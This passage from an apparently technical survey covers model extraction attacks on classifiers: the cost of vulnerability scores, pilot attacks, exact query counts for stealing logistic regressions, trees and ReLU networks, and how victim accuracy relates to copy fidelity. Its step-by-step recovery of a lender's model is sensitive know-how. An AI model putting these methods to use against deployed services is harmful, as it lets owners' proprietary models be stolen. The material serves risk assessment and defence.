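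To fit the probabilities, they listed all 32 combinations of the five attacks and marked which attributes each combination reveals according to the literature. For an attacker who only predicts the design from answers, the network gives medium knowledge a probability of 0.7983. If the attacker also copies the function through queries, high knowledge becomes the most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.7354. Adding the other three attacks does not change that figure.

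The figure of 0.7354 is not a success rate. The 32 records state only whether an attack reveals an attribute, and none describes a failed attempt. The shortfall from 1 must therefore come from the prior, the initial belief that the fitting method combines with the data, which still affects the result when there are so few records. The probabilities for observing hardware activity are also identical to those for predicting the design from answers, even though Duddu and Rao describe the hardware attack as more accurate.

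The calculation uses no information about a particular victim, so two classifiers that face the same attacks get the same estimate. The estimate also concerns knowledge of the design, which is different from fidelity. Duddu and Rao assign low knowledge a probability of 0.7272 for an attacker who only copies the function through queries. Yet in *Attackers Can Do Better*, a ResNet-18 reached 93.40% fidelity to a ResNet-34 through this kind of attack, using original images and hard labels.

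The network is better suited to comparing attackers than victims. An owner could use it to consider what customers might learn by running the model on their own hardware instead of querying it remotely. To adapt it to one victim, the owner could replace the records from the literature with the results of attacks on that victim, but would then have to run those attacks.

### The running cost of a gradient score

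The score that Zhang and colleagues propose, model recovery complexity (MRC), measures how complex a function the victim learned. Its calculation requires the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between inputs based on the gradients of the victim's outputs. For $N$ inputs, $K$ classes and $p$ parameters, the time to compute the table grows as

$$(NK)^2\,p,$$

because there is an entry for every pair of outputs and each entry is a sum over all the parameters. With the whole CIFAR-10 training set, it would take more than 1,000 GPU hours, far longer than the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a small sample.

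For the model with nearly 40 million parameters, computing the score with 100 inputs took 269 seconds, while the attack took 2,980 seconds, about 11 times as long. But MER-Inspector, a method for naming the riskier of two models, used scores from 400 inputs for most datasets to reach its best-known result, a comparison accuracy of 89.58%. Four times as many inputs mean 16 times as many entries in the table. If the time grew in the same way, a score from 400 inputs would take 4,304 seconds, longer than the attack.

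A chart in the paper suggests the true figure may be higher still. Zhang and colleagues plot the times for 100, 200 and 400 inputs on an axis that runs to 25,000 seconds, though 3,000 would have been enough for the two times they state. If they fitted the axis to the data in the usual way, the slowest score took more than 20,000 seconds, about seven times as long as the attack. Memory may be part of the reason. With 400 inputs and ten classes, there are 4,000 gradients of nearly 40 million numbers each. Storing them all at standard precision would take about 600 gigabytes, and each graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory.

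The saving is therefore clear only for the smaller sample, which can give a less accurate ranking. The victim in the timing comparison appears to be LeViT-384, since it is the only victim of that size. With 100 inputs, its score is that of the easiest to copy of the four LeViT models on CIFAR-10, but it ranked third in the actual attack. With 400 inputs, ranking by score puts all four in the correct order.

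Zhang and colleagues consider 100 inputs sufficient for smaller models. With that many, the score perfectly ranks their six CIFAR-10 WideResNets but not their three ResNets, whose scores were 0.00106, 0.00101 and 0.00106 while measured fidelity fell from 81.35% to 80.31%.

### How many assessments repay the setup

MER-Inspector combines the score with victim accuracy using a comparator, a small neural network that learns from victims whose fidelity is already known. Zhang and colleagues used 80 such victims, 16 architectures on each of five datasets. Training the comparator this way requires attacking all 80 victims before it can assess other models without an attack.

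Let $a$ be the time for one attack and $s$ the time for one score. The setup takes $80(a + s)$, and each later assessment saves $a - s$, so the number of assessments needed to break even is

$$n = \frac{80\,(a+s)}{a-s}.$$

With $a = 2{,}980$ and $s = 269$, the setup takes 72 hours, and it takes 96 assessments to save that much time. If the victims don't already exist, the setup also includes training them, which takes 2.5 times as long as the attack on average because victims need more passes through the data.

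| Time per score | Assessments to break even, if the 80 victims exist | If someone must train them |
|---|---|---|
| 269 s (100 inputs) | 96 | 316 |
| 1,076 s (400 inputs, time proportional to inputs) | 171 | 484 |
| 4,304 s (400 inputs, time growing with the square) | Never | Never |

The calculation assumes that every model takes as long as the one with nearly 40 million parameters, that each later assessment replaces one simple attack, and that the comparator works on new models without further training. Most of the 80 victims were smaller, with as few as about 272,000 parameters, so the real setup took less time. Later assessments would also save less time on smaller models.

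Using the comparator in place of a more resource-intensive attack has limited benefit, because the owner has to run that attack on all 80 victims to train the comparator. Making up for this setup always takes at least 80 assessments. If attacks improve enough to change how the victims rank, the owner has to repeat much of the setup.

An owner who releases a few classifiers a year would do less work by attacking each one than by setting up a comparator. A marketplace that hosts thousands could save enough work to justify the setup, and so could a group of owners who shared a comparator, provided it worked for their tasks. An owner choosing between two models of the same family can skip the comparator and compare their scores directly. Even after the setup, MER-Inspector shows only which of two models is riskier, whereas an attack also gives a fidelity figure.

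### Pilot attacks

A pilot attack uses a small query budget to predict the result of an attack with a larger one. Researchers have published little on using pilot attacks to assess victim models, and there seems to be no tested procedure for extrapolating fidelity from small budgets. The available evidence comes from papers that varied the budget for other reasons.

*Attackers Can Do Better* has the most useful figures. Each cell below gives the fidelity to SimpleNet, the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the pre-trained ResNet-34, in that order.

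| Surrogate and query images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, original | 81.31 / 82.50 / 82.68% | 87.37 / 88.54 / 88.94% | 91.71 / 93.40 / 95.44% |
| ResNet-34, original | 80.01 / 78.74 / 81.79% | 86.26 / 87.24 / 90.91% | 91.95 / 93.50 / 96.84% |
| ResNet-18, generated | 65.86 / 66.32 / 67.10% | 70.55 / 69.52 / 72.14% | 78.78 / 77.28 / 74.00% |
| SimpleNet, generated | 23.10 / 24.58 / 23.57% | 40.77 / 37.78 / 35.04% | 68.35 / 68.34 / 51.01% |

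With original images, 5,000 queries were enough to rank the three victims in their final order. With 1,000, the ResNet-34 surrogate reversed the order of two of them. With generated images, a ResNet-18 pilot of either 1,000 or 5,000 queries would have ranked the pre-trained victim as the easiest to copy, but it was the hardest at 45,000. A SimpleNet pilot of 1,000 queries showed almost no sign of the 17-point gap that appeared with more queries between the pre-trained victim and the other two.

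The same figures allow a simple test of extrapolation. Suppose that disagreement, the share of test inputs on which surrogate and victim differ, follows a power law in the number of queries $n$:

$$1 - F(n) = c\,n^{-b}.$$

Two pilot attacks are enough to determine $c$ and $b$. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and a surrogate of the same design, disagreement was 21.26% at 1,000 original images and 12.76% at 5,000. The formula then predicts 6.36% disagreement at 45,000 images, or 93.64% fidelity. The measured fidelity was 93.50%.

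When a pre-trained surrogate learned from real photographs, the prediction is within 1.5 points of the measured fidelity in all nine cases, and the order of the victims is right. These cases are the first two rows of the table and a ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10. For a SimpleNet surrogate trained on original images, the predictions are two to three points too low, though the order is still right. For a ResNet-18 trained on generated images, the predictions are off by three to four points, and the victim with the highest predicted fidelity is not the easiest to copy.

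With the same number of passes through the data, the two pilots would take about 13% as long as the full attack, close to the 9% for the score from 100 inputs. Unlike the score, the pilots give a fidelity figure and need neither the victim's weights nor a comparator. The test covers only three victims on one task, so the formula may do worse elsewhere.

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) attacked classifiers of indoor scenes with 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries. At every budget, surrogates agreed more closely with victims built on foundation models (large, broadly trained networks) than with victims built on ResNets. This gives some support to comparing victims with a small pilot attack, but the gap was smaller at low budgets, so a pilot might miss a modest difference.

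*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four attacks on models that generate text, rather than on classifiers. Three of the attacks lost fidelity when the budget rose from 100 queries to 10,000, two of them sharply. The power law could not have predicted this, because it assumes that fidelity always rises with more queries.

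## Model classes whose extraction cost can be calculated

For some simple classifiers, an owner can calculate, without running an attack, how many queries a perfect copy takes. The calculation compares the number of unknown quantities in the model with the amount of information in each answer.

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

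$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}.$$

An attacker who receives $p$ can reverse the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta.$$

The attacker chose the features and can compute the left-hand side from the answer, so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights and the bias. Since there are $d+1$ unknowns, $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find them.

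Suppose a lender scores applicants on income ($x_1$) and debt ($x_2$), in some convenient unit, with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.2. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three made-up applicants:

| Income, debt | Probability of acceptance | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6225 | $w_1 + w_2 + \beta = 0.5$ |
| 2, 1 | 0.7858 | $2w_1 + w_2 + \beta = 1.3$ |
| 1, 4 | 0.2689 | $w_1 + 4w_2 + \beta = -1.0$ |

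Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $w_1 = 0.8$. Subtracting it from the third gives $3w_2 = -1.5$, so $w_2 = -0.5$. The first equation then gives $\beta = 0.2$, and the attacker now has the lender's model.

The queries are suitable if no equation follows from the others. If the third applicant had an income of 3 and a debt of 1, the equation would be $3w_1 + w_2 + \beta = 2.1$, which follows from the first two. Randomly chosen inputs almost never have this problem. Rounding matters more. If the lender rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the original three queries would give weights of 0.84 and −0.49 and a bias of 0.15, and the attacker would need more queries to average out the error.

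Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for a range of two-class datasets. With $d+1$ queries, every copy matched its victim on all the inputs they tested. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Once the query budget reaches $d+1$, the extraction risk is 1 regardless of the victim's accuracy or the size of its training set.

With $c$ classes and $d$ features, the model has $c(d+1)$ parameters. Tramèr and colleagues found one query per parameter sufficient, which means 650 queries for a classifier of ten digits with 64 features. In the most common version of the model, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the features, so 65 exact answers should be enough in principle for this classifier.

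The count can also be too low if the service transforms inputs before passing them to the model. Amazon's default settings sorted each numeric value into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attacker first had to find the edges of the bins, so extracting a model with two features took 278 queries instead of three. Those queries still cost only three cents at Amazon's prices.

### Linear classifiers that return only labels

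An attacker who sees just the hard label learns only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. In the lender's case, the boundary is the line $0.8x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.2 = 0$. At an income of 1, the lender accepts an applicant with a debt of 1 and rejects one with a debt of 4, so the boundary lies between those debts. The attacker tries the midpoint, 2.5, which is rejected, then 1.75, and keeps halving the interval. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.003. Repeating the search at an income of 2 gives a second point, and two points determine the line.

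This takes 24 queries instead of three, and the result is approximate. The attacker also can't learn the scale of the weights, because doubling all three numbers would change the probabilities but none of the labels. Fidelity depends only on the labels, so not knowing the scale doesn't reduce it.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) points out that model extraction is a familiar problem in active learning. Some active learners can make up their own inputs and ask for the labels, as an attacker does. An upper bound on the number of queries such a learner needs therefore also applies to an attack.

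For a linear classifier, let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the true weights and the estimated ones, after scaling both to length 1. A learner that receives randomly drawn examples needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ of them. One that chooses its queries needs a number that grows as

$$d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logarithm comes from the halving, because each further digit of precision takes a fixed number of queries. With 64 features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries, while $d/\varepsilon$ is 640,000. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a copy this close disagrees with the victim on about three in 100,000 inputs.

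An attacker needs 65 queries when the service returns probabilities, and hiding the probabilities raised that number about 14-fold. Tramèr and colleagues had found a 50-fold increase with an older method, which took about 2,050 queries on average. When they stopped earlier, after an average of 827 queries, the copy already matched the victim on over 99% of inputs.

An owner might try to raise the count further by giving some wrong answers. Suppose the service flips each label independently with probability $\rho$. An attacker can repeat every query and take the majority answer, and better algorithms avoid most of the repetition. According to the bounds that Chandrasekaran and colleagues collect, the number of queries then grows as

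$$\frac{d}{(1-2\rho)^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Flipping 10% of labels multiplies the number of queries by about 1.6, which offers little protection, while flipping 40% multiplies it by 25. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the increase moderate for low values of $\rho$, but it is large at higher values. In their experiment with 64 features and 40% of labels flipped, the attack took 36,546 queries, about 40 times as many as without noise, though the two experiments used different algorithms. Even so, the larger attack would have cost only $3.65, and a service that is wrong 40% of the time is of little use to honest customers.

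Noise that depends on the input is harder to remove. One defence draws a slightly different model for each query, so its answers are unreliable mainly near the decision boundary, where active learners send most of their queries. In tests, the active learners failed against this defence, but a learner that did not choose its queries adaptively succeeded.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, until it reaches a leaf that determines the output. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output, so the attacker has to find the boundaries of each leaf rather than solve equations.

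Tramèr and colleagues extracted decision trees using the confidence values that BigML returned. These values often differ between leaves, so an attacker can use them to detect when a query has reached a different leaf. The attack starts from one input, varies each feature in turn, and uses binary search to find the thresholds. It then repeats the process from every new leaf it discovers.

The number of queries should therefore grow with the number of leaves times the number of features. The attack copied four of eight public trees perfectly. For a credit tree with 26 leaves and 11 features, it used 1,722 queries, about six per combination of leaf and feature. A tax tree with 318 leaves and 31 features took 101,057, about ten per combination. The other two took about nine and 29 queries per combination, so the product only roughly predicts the number of queries needed.

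The form of the answer again made a large difference to extraction. BigML also answered queries with missing features, which let the attacker explore a tree from the top down. Extracting the tax tree this way took 29,609 queries. The first method could miss whole branches when many leaves shared the same confidence value. On a tree with 193 leaves and 28 distinct confidence values, it reached 92.45% fidelity, while queries with missing features reached 100%.

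Labels alone can also be enough to extract a model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an older algorithm that extracts decision trees with yes-or-no features this way. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is here the share of inputs on which the copy may be wrong.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some services explain a rejection by describing the smallest change that would have reversed it, called a counterfactual. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier exactly. The number depends on how the service measures the size of a change.

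If counterfactuals are chosen by straight-line distance, one counterfactual and one ordinary label are enough to recover a flat boundary and the class on each side. The shortest route from a point to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the ratios of the weights, and the end point shows where the boundary lies. In the lender's case, the closest acceptable profile to the applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4 has an income of 1.899 and a debt of 3.438. The change is +0.899 in income and −0.562 in debt, which has the same ratio as the weights 0.8 and −0.5.

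The same holds for a classifier with a thousand features, where the equation-solving attack needs 1,001 queries. It also holds for any distance measure that is differentiable (has no sharp corners) away from zero.

If the service instead measures a change by summing the absolute changes to each feature, the smallest change alters only the feature with the largest weight, here by raising income from 1 to 2.25. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and which weight is larger, but not the ratio between the weights. Otto and colleagues prove that $d+1$ counterfactuals suffice in this case, provided that the first query is not on the boundary. If the service returns robust counterfactuals, which remain valid after small further changes, the attacker also needs $d+1$ ordinary labels, which doubles the total.

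The table compares the counts for a linear classifier with 64 features.

| What the service returns | Queries | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 label | Exact |
| Probability | 65 | Exact |
| Counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | 65 | Exact |
| Robust counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | 65, plus 65 labels | Exact |
| Label | 900 | Weights within 0.0001 |
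| Label, 40% of them flipped | 36,546 | Weights within 0.0001 |

The model is equally complex in every row, but the count ranges from two to more than 36,000. For models this simple, the owner's choice of what to return can matter more than the choice of model. A score computed from the weights alone would not reflect this difference.

The proofs assume that the service finds the closest counterfactual and that features can take any value. A lender that suggests only changes an applicant could make, or rounds them to whole numbers, would reveal less per query. The approach also extends beyond linear models. Otto and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Khouna and others, who used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees exactly and proved guarantees on the number of queries.

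### Why neural networks are harder to copy exactly

Counting unknowns works less well for neural networks because the equations are not linear, so the fitting procedure can produce a network that comes close to the victim without matching it. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters to a victim's probabilities. One query per parameter gave 98.68% fidelity, and five per parameter gave 99.96%.

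In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the width of the network. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with a single hidden layer of $3k$ units that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy exactly, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can have. These networks return zero except on a tiny region of inputs, which the attacker has to find. With 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and 12 hidden units ($k = 4$), $p^k$ is about 4.3 billion.

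Deciding whether two networks behave identically is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case, so an attacker may have no practical way to confirm that a copy is exact.

To copy a deep network with random weights even approximately, methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, such as ordinary gradient descent, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. But trained networks don't have random weights, and the experiments in earlier sections show that attackers can often copy them well.

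### Recovering weights from numeric outputs

The networks people train usually differ from the needle-in-a-haystack construction, and attackers can recover some of them almost exactly. The attacks exploit the most common activation function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and at each crease one unit switches on or off.

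A network with one input and one hidden unit might compute $f(x) = 3\max(0, 2x - 4)$. An attacker who gradually raises $x$ sees an output of zero until $x = 2$ and then a slope of 6. The position of this bend and the change of slope give the attacker $6\max(0, x - 2)$, which has different weights from the victim's network but is the same function. With many inputs, the attacker measures the change of slope in each direction at a bend, which gives the ratios between that unit's weights. Further queries determine on which side of the bend the unit is active. Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, they can subtract its effect and move on to the next.

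Jagielski and colleagues extracted networks with one hidden layer using about 12 queries per parameter. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and one with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million. Fidelity on test images was 100% for the smaller network and 99.98% for the larger. When they added a training step to correct errors, they reached 400,000 parameters at the same rate, with 99.31% fidelity.

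Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated extraction like breaking a cipher and extended the attack to networks with up to three hidden layers. They recovered a network of 100,480 parameters with about three million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the victim's by more than $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and others replaced the slowest step, whose running time grew exponentially, with a much faster one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that they extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters.

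These attacks need favourable conditions. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker:

- knows the number and size of the layers
- can send any numbers as input, not only valid images
- sees the network's raw output
- faces a victim that computes with 64-bit precision and uses only ReLUs

An interface that accepts only ordinary image files would violate the second assumption, because 256 brightness levels are too coarse to locate a bend precisely.

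Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack to a ReLU variant that passes negative values at a different slope, and shows that class probabilities can replace raw outputs, even when the service returns only the highest few. It does not solve the case of networks whose layers are much wider than their input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the first condition. The precision requirement remains a serious obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) finds that the existing polynomial-time attacks do not apply to the models it targets, which are larger convolutional networks (the usual type for images) that compute with 16-bit numbers.

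The activation function can also affect how much an attacker recovers. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU networks with networks that use the Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. On their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 units of the deepest hidden layer with the Leaky ReLU and none with the ReLU, probably because a ReLU passes on no information while it is off. They had access to the victim's gradients and internal values, so the comparison does not show what an attacker without that access could recover.

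### Recovering weights from labels

Until 2024, researchers regarded hard labels as a defence against exact recovery. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, then recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone. The number of queries grows as

$$d \cdot 2^n \cdot \log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden units and $\epsilon$ is the chosen precision. Each additional unit doubles the count, so the attack suits networks with many inputs and few units. It also works only for victims with two classes.

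At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and others presented a polynomial-time attack on hard-label networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that the attack can take exponential time when some units are almost always on. To learn such a unit's weights, the attacker has to observe it switching off, which becomes exponentially harder with depth. Missing a single unit can stop the attack. The paper also proposed a way to recover the missing weights from the next layer.

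In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. Recovering the first layer took about 21 million queries, and the second took 1.8 billion. After 4.9 billion queries, they had recovered 26 of the 64 units in the third layer, and they stopped there to allow a comparison with an earlier method.

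They also recovered both convolutional layers of the small early network LeNet-5, using 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours. Those layers have only about 2,600 parameters, so the attack used roughly 800,000 queries per parameter. The queries would have cost about $209,000 at Amazon's 2019 price of $0.0001 per prediction. An earlier attack on the same layers that used raw outputs needed 164 million queries, about a thirteenth as many.

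Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack, from first query to finished copy, on trained networks without access to their internals. The networks classified digits and clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Every copy agreed with its victim on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, a figure that is not comparable with the fidelities on test images reported elsewhere. It is a strong result because surrogates trained in the ordinary way usually do much worse on noise than on images, as the clothing classifier of Jagielski and colleagues showed.

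Exact recovery from numeric outputs has worked on models with up to about a million parameters. Complete black-box recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone has so far been shown only for networks with 16-unit layers, although attackers can recover parts of larger networks.

### What the counts leave open for a large image classifier

If the rate of 12 queries per parameter carried over to a ResNet-34, which has 21 million parameters, an exact copy would take about 250 million queries, and far more with hard labels. This is little reassurance to the network's owner, because an attacker can reach high fidelity without recovering the exact weights. Attackers passed 93% fidelity with 45,000 hard labels against a ResNet-34, and with 4,000 queries against the CIFAR-10 victim of Jagielski and colleagues. Both attacks used far fewer queries than the 150,000 needed to copy a network of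 12,500 parameters exactly.

Exact extraction can take far more queries than high-fidelity extraction. Copying the needle-in-a-haystack network exactly takes billions of queries, but a model that always returns zero matches it on all but about one input in 4.3 billion and takes no queries to build. A proof that exact extraction is hard therefore puts no useful limit on the fidelity an attacker can achieve.

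If an attacker's query budget exceeds the number of queries needed for exact extraction and the attack's assumptions hold, the extraction risk is 1 or very close to it, and the owner doesn't need a vulnerability score. Anyone who sells access to a logistic regression and returns probabilities is in this position, because no practical query limit would stop a customer from sending the few dozen inputs required. For a large network, the owner needs to know how quickly fidelity rises at budgets far below the number needed for exact extraction. The number of parameters is a poor guide to this, so complexity scores for deep networks are meant to measure the learned function instead.

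## Victim accuracy as a predictor

Most owners measure their classifier's test accuracy before they release it, so accuracy would be the most convenient predictor of extraction risk if it worked. One study reports that attackers copy accurate victims much more faithfully than inaccurate ones, but a larger study reports nearly the opposite. Differences in how the researchers trained their surrogates probably explain part of the disagreement, and the rest remains unexplained.

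### How the two accuracies limit fidelity

The victim, with accuracy $a$, is usually more accurate than the surrogate, with accuracy $b$. In that case the limits on fidelity $F$ given earlier are the same as

$$b-(1-a)\;\le\;F\;\le\;b+(1-a).$$

Fidelity therefore equals the surrogate's accuracy, plus or minus at most the victim's error rate.

In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked a ResNet20 with 90.94% accuracy and obtained a surrogate with 80.27% accuracy. These accuracies limit fidelity to between 71.2% and 89.3%. The measured fidelity was 81.35%, about a point above the surrogate's accuracy. Fidelity was similarly close to the surrogate's accuracy for the other 15 victims, and on CIFAR-10 the difference never exceeded 1.1 points.

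Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove half of this result, the upper limit, in their kernel-based analysis, but the proof doesn't need kernel theory. If the surrogate is wrong about an input, either the victim is wrong too or the two disagree, so the surrogate's error rate can't exceed the victim's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

The same three figures also show where the agreement comes from. Let $j$ be the share of inputs on which both models are right. Both are wrong on a share $1-a-b+j$, and they can agree only in these two cases, so

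$$F \le j + (1-a-b+j), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad j \ge \frac{F+a+b-1}{2}.$$

For the ResNet20, $j$ is at least 76.3%. At least 94% of the agreement therefore came from images that both models classified correctly, and shared mistakes contributed at most 5.1 percentage points.

The victim's accuracy sets only the width of the fidelity interval. If the surrogate is 80% accurate, raising the victim's accuracy from 90% to 95% narrows the interval from 70–90% to 75–85%, but the centre stays at 80%. For accurate victims, then, victim accuracy predicts fidelity well mainly if more accurate victims tend to produce more accurate surrogates.

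### Why an accurate victim could be easier to copy

*Attackers Can Do Better* gives a reason to expect this. Its surrogates reproduced a victim's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes, so the paper calls victim accuracy a bottleneck for fidelity. The surrogate that was more accurate than its victim (96.67% against 93.61%) had 93.50% fidelity. These figures imply that it matched at least 98% of the victim's correct answers and at most about 25% of its mistakes.

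An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests the same. They trained 90 surrogates of one clothing classifier and ranked the test images by how typical each was of its class. With their best measures of typicality, nearly all the surrogates gave the victim's answer on roughly the more typical half of the images. The disagreements were concentrated on unusual images, where classifiers also tend to make mistakes.

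Suppose that a surrogate matches the victim's correct answers at a rate $r_c$ and its mistakes at a rate $r_m$. Then

$$F = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_m.$$

With $r_c = 0.98$ and $r_m = 0.25$, raising victim accuracy from 90% to 95% raises fidelity from 90.7% to 94.4%.

The direct evidence comes from only three victims. The more accurate the victim, the higher the fidelity of a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on 45,000 original images. The most accurate victim was also the only pre-trained one, so its accuracy may not be the reason its surrogate had the highest fidelity. *Attackers Can Do Better* limits its conclusion to stronger attackers, and reports that surrogates trained from scratch did worse against the pre-trained victim than against the less accurate ResNet-34. *Examining the Threat Landscape* also found that surrogates agreed more with more accurate victims, but those victims were built on foundation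 models.

### Two studies with opposite results

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.9364 and a Kendall correlation of 0.85 between victim accuracy and fidelity. Their published results for the 16 CIFAR-10 victims give similar values, 0.95 and 0.83. For their other datasets, the results give Pearson correlations of 0.90 for STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 0.88 for CIFAR-100, 0.86 for CelebA (faces) and 0.55 for FashionMNIST (clothing). The correlation may be lowest for FashionMNIST because the victims' accuracies vary so little there, from 92% to 95.3%.

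In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked 389 public image classifiers and found that victim accuracy correlated negatively with surrogate accuracy, with coefficients of −0.693 on CIFAR-10, −0.603 on SVHN, −0.873 on CIFAR-100 and −0.844 on ImageNet. For most ImageNet victims above 75% accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy stayed below 40%. For RegNetY-320, which has about 145 million parameters, the surrogate's accuracy was 25.6%. They also found newer ImageNet models harder to copy than older ones, which they think may be due to their higher accuracy.

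The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Positive correlation | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 16 per dataset, trained by the researchers | 389 public models |
| Surrogate's design | Same as the victim's | ResNet-18 for every victim |
| Query images | All of the victim's training images | Half of them |
| Surrogate's training | 100 passes through the data | 30 passes |
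| What accuracy is compared with | Fidelity | Surrogate accuracy |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite the larger study as demonstrating "a significant correlation" between victim accuracy and both surrogate accuracy and fidelity. They say their own findings further confirm this, but don't mention that the earlier correlations are negative. A reader who reads only this citation would think the two studies agree.

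Zhang, Li and colleagues credit Jagielski and colleagues with observing the negative correlation earlier. But that paper reports no such correlation for surrogates trained on a victim's answers. Its closest result comes from recovering the exact weights of digit classifiers. As the victims grew larger, their accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.7% and fidelity fell by 0.02 points. The paper attributes the drop to numerical errors in the recovery, which have nothing to do with how well a surrogate learns. The only evidence for the negative correlation therefore comes from the public models.

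### What could explain the change of sign

One study measured surrogate accuracy and the other measured fidelity, but this difference doesn't explain their disagreement. For the 16 CIFAR-10 victims in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' study, both measures have a correlation of 0.95 with victim accuracy. Surrogate accuracy and fidelity were also almost perfectly correlated with each other across all 389 public models, although that correlation pools datasets of very different difficulty.

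Much of the positive result is probably due to each surrogate having the same design as its victim. Zhang, Hu and colleagues copied each DenseNet with a DenseNet and each LeViT with a LeViT. A victim's accuracy then shows how well its design learns the task from a given set of images, and the surrogate has to learn the same task from the same images with that design. The two accuracies would tend to rise together even if every victim's answers were equally easy to learn from.

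The size of the effect supports this explanation. If the matching rates $r_c$ and $r_m$ were the same for every victim, an extra point of victim accuracy could add at most one point of fidelity. In the best linear fit across the 16 CIFAR-10 victims, fidelity rises by 1.27 points per point of accuracy, or by 2.45 points if the four LeViT models are excluded. The surrogates of accurate victims must therefore have matched correct answers more often, as expected if they had better designs.

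Using the same surrogate for every victim removes this link, but that alone should weaken the correlation rather than reverse it. *Attackers Can Do Better* also used the same surrogate, a ResNet-18, for every victim, and it copied the more accurate victims better when it had real photographs. That surrogate had the advantage of ImageNet pre-training, which the surrogates of the public models apparently lacked.

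The smaller query set is an unlikely cause. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested attackers with 20,000 queries, fewer than half the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set, and victim accuracy still predicted which victim was riskier in most pairs.

No experiment has varied the length of training on its own, but there is good evidence that the public models' surrogates were weak. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 79.6% of their victims' accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues used ordinary training on only 4,000 answers, and their surrogate reached 86.51% accuracy, which is 90% of its victim's 95.75%. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where the public models' surrogates averaged 36.3% accuracy and their victims 73.1%. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a more accurate victim (84.2%), queried it with only a tenth of the training images, and obtained a surrogate with 64.5% accuracy. They used a larger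 network and also trained it on images they had not sent to the victim. High victim accuracy therefore does not prevent a capable attacker from building a good surrogate.

Weak surrogates explain low scores, but not why the scores fell as victims became more accurate. Accurate victims may give less informative outputs for their own training images. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) found that surrogates were less faithful when attackers queried the victim with part of its training set than when they used fresh images of the same kind. For a small network trained on STL-10, fidelity was 52.5% with training images and 66.3% with fresh ones. Liu, Wen and colleagues suggest that victims are more confident about images they were trained on, so the soft labels contain less information. The attackers using training images also had 30% fewer images, which may account for some of the gap.

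If the most accurate public models are also the most confident, their outputs would be the least useful for training a surrogate. This is a conjecture, because Zhang, Li and colleagues do not report how confident their victims were. To test it, researchers could train the same ResNet-18 on each victim's outputs until it stops improving, and compare each result with a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels.

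### Poorly trained victims

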